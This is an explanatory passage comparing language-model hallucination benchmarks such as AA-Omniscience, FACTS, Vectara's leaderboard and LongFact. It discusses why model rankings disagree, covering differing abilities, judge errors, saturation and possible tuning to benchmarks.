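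The models that recall the most on AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult short questions, also score near the top on FACTS Parametric. At the launch of AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three are among the top five of the 15 models on FACTS Parametric. The AA-Omniscience ranking by hallucination rate is very different. Claude models had the lowest rates because they more often declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

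Results agree less well between FACTS Grounding and Vectara's test, which both measure faithfulness to a supplied text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came third and fourth on FACTS Grounding, but both did badly on Vectara's new set of articles. Part of the difference in rank is because Vectara ranks more models, including many small ones that FACTS doesn't cover.

TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 2.6% on Vectara's old set, which was worse than GPT-5's but better than Grok 4's. Grok 4 also ranks well behind the other two on FACTS Grounding, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks ahead of GPT-5 there.

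Results can differ just as much between parts of the FACTS suite. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory and 20 points higher on search, but 5 points lower on grounding. The margin of error on each score is about 2 points, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The correlation calculated from the rankings of all 15 models is 1 if the order is the same on two parts and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It is about 0.3 between grounding and memory, 0.2 between memory and search, and almost 0 between grounding and search. These figures are imprecise with so few models, but they give little reason to expect a model that is good at one part to be good at another.

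The pattern continued with newer models. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search (85.56%) and memory (78.93%), while GPT-5.2 led on grounding.

### Why the rankings differ

Some of these reversals make sense if the tests measure different abilities. Recalling a fact, finding it online and keeping to a supplied document are separate tasks, and a model can improve at one without improving at the others. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 31% of the memory questions correctly but 73% of the search questions, so it doesn't need to remember much to do well with a search engine.

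*HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on artificial grid worlds, gives a more extreme example. On its hardest tasks, o3 had the lowest hallucination rate, 15.5%, against 17.1% for the much newer GPT-5.5. The gap is small, but o3's first place is surprising because it did so badly on LongFact and FACTS Grounding.

Vectara and FACTS Grounding both measure faithfulness to a text, so a difference in the abilities they test is a less convincing explanation for their disagreement. Their judges and rules probably matter more. For example, Vectara forbids inference, while FACTS also requires the response to address the request.

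Changing the judge and the tasks can greatly change models' hallucination rates without changing their order. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16.05% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 2.6% and 4.4% on Vectara's old leaderboard.

A judge's mistakes matter most when error rates are low. If o3 wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, that alone would produce an error rate like GPT-5's on LongFact. People agreed with OpenAI's judge for ChatGPT conversations on only 75% of claims, though OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and thought its judge was usually better at finding errors. Fan and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 87.9% of decisions about content, in a small test of about 120 claims. Mistakes on that scale could reverse the ranking of two models with similar HalluHard rates, but they could hardly account for a rate of 60%.

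Low rates also leave little room for improvement. This problem, called saturation, was one reason Vectara replaced its old articles. Fan and colleagues describe the same problem with SimpleQA, where GPT-5 with web search answers 95.1% of the questions correctly and about 3% of the questions are faulty. On LongFact, saturation helps explain why GPT-5 shows no advantage over GPT-4o. It can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor on FACTS Grounding, where even the best model failed about a quarter of the time.

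Developers may also tune their models to particular benchmarks. Ant Group's team described doing so with Vectara's judge, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose enough about their training for anyone to tell whether they do. GPT-5's much larger gains on long answers could mean that OpenAI rewarded a low share of incorrect claims, or that the model became better at leaving out doubtful details for some other reason. Comparing finished models can't show that tuning to a benchmark caused a gain.

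A good result on a second test doesn't rule out tuning either, because the two tests may use similar prompts or judges. Knowing which tests a developer built or first used after training would help. In September 2026, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify this for its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The same information about factuality tests would rule out direct training on their prompts, though the model could still have trained on similar ones.
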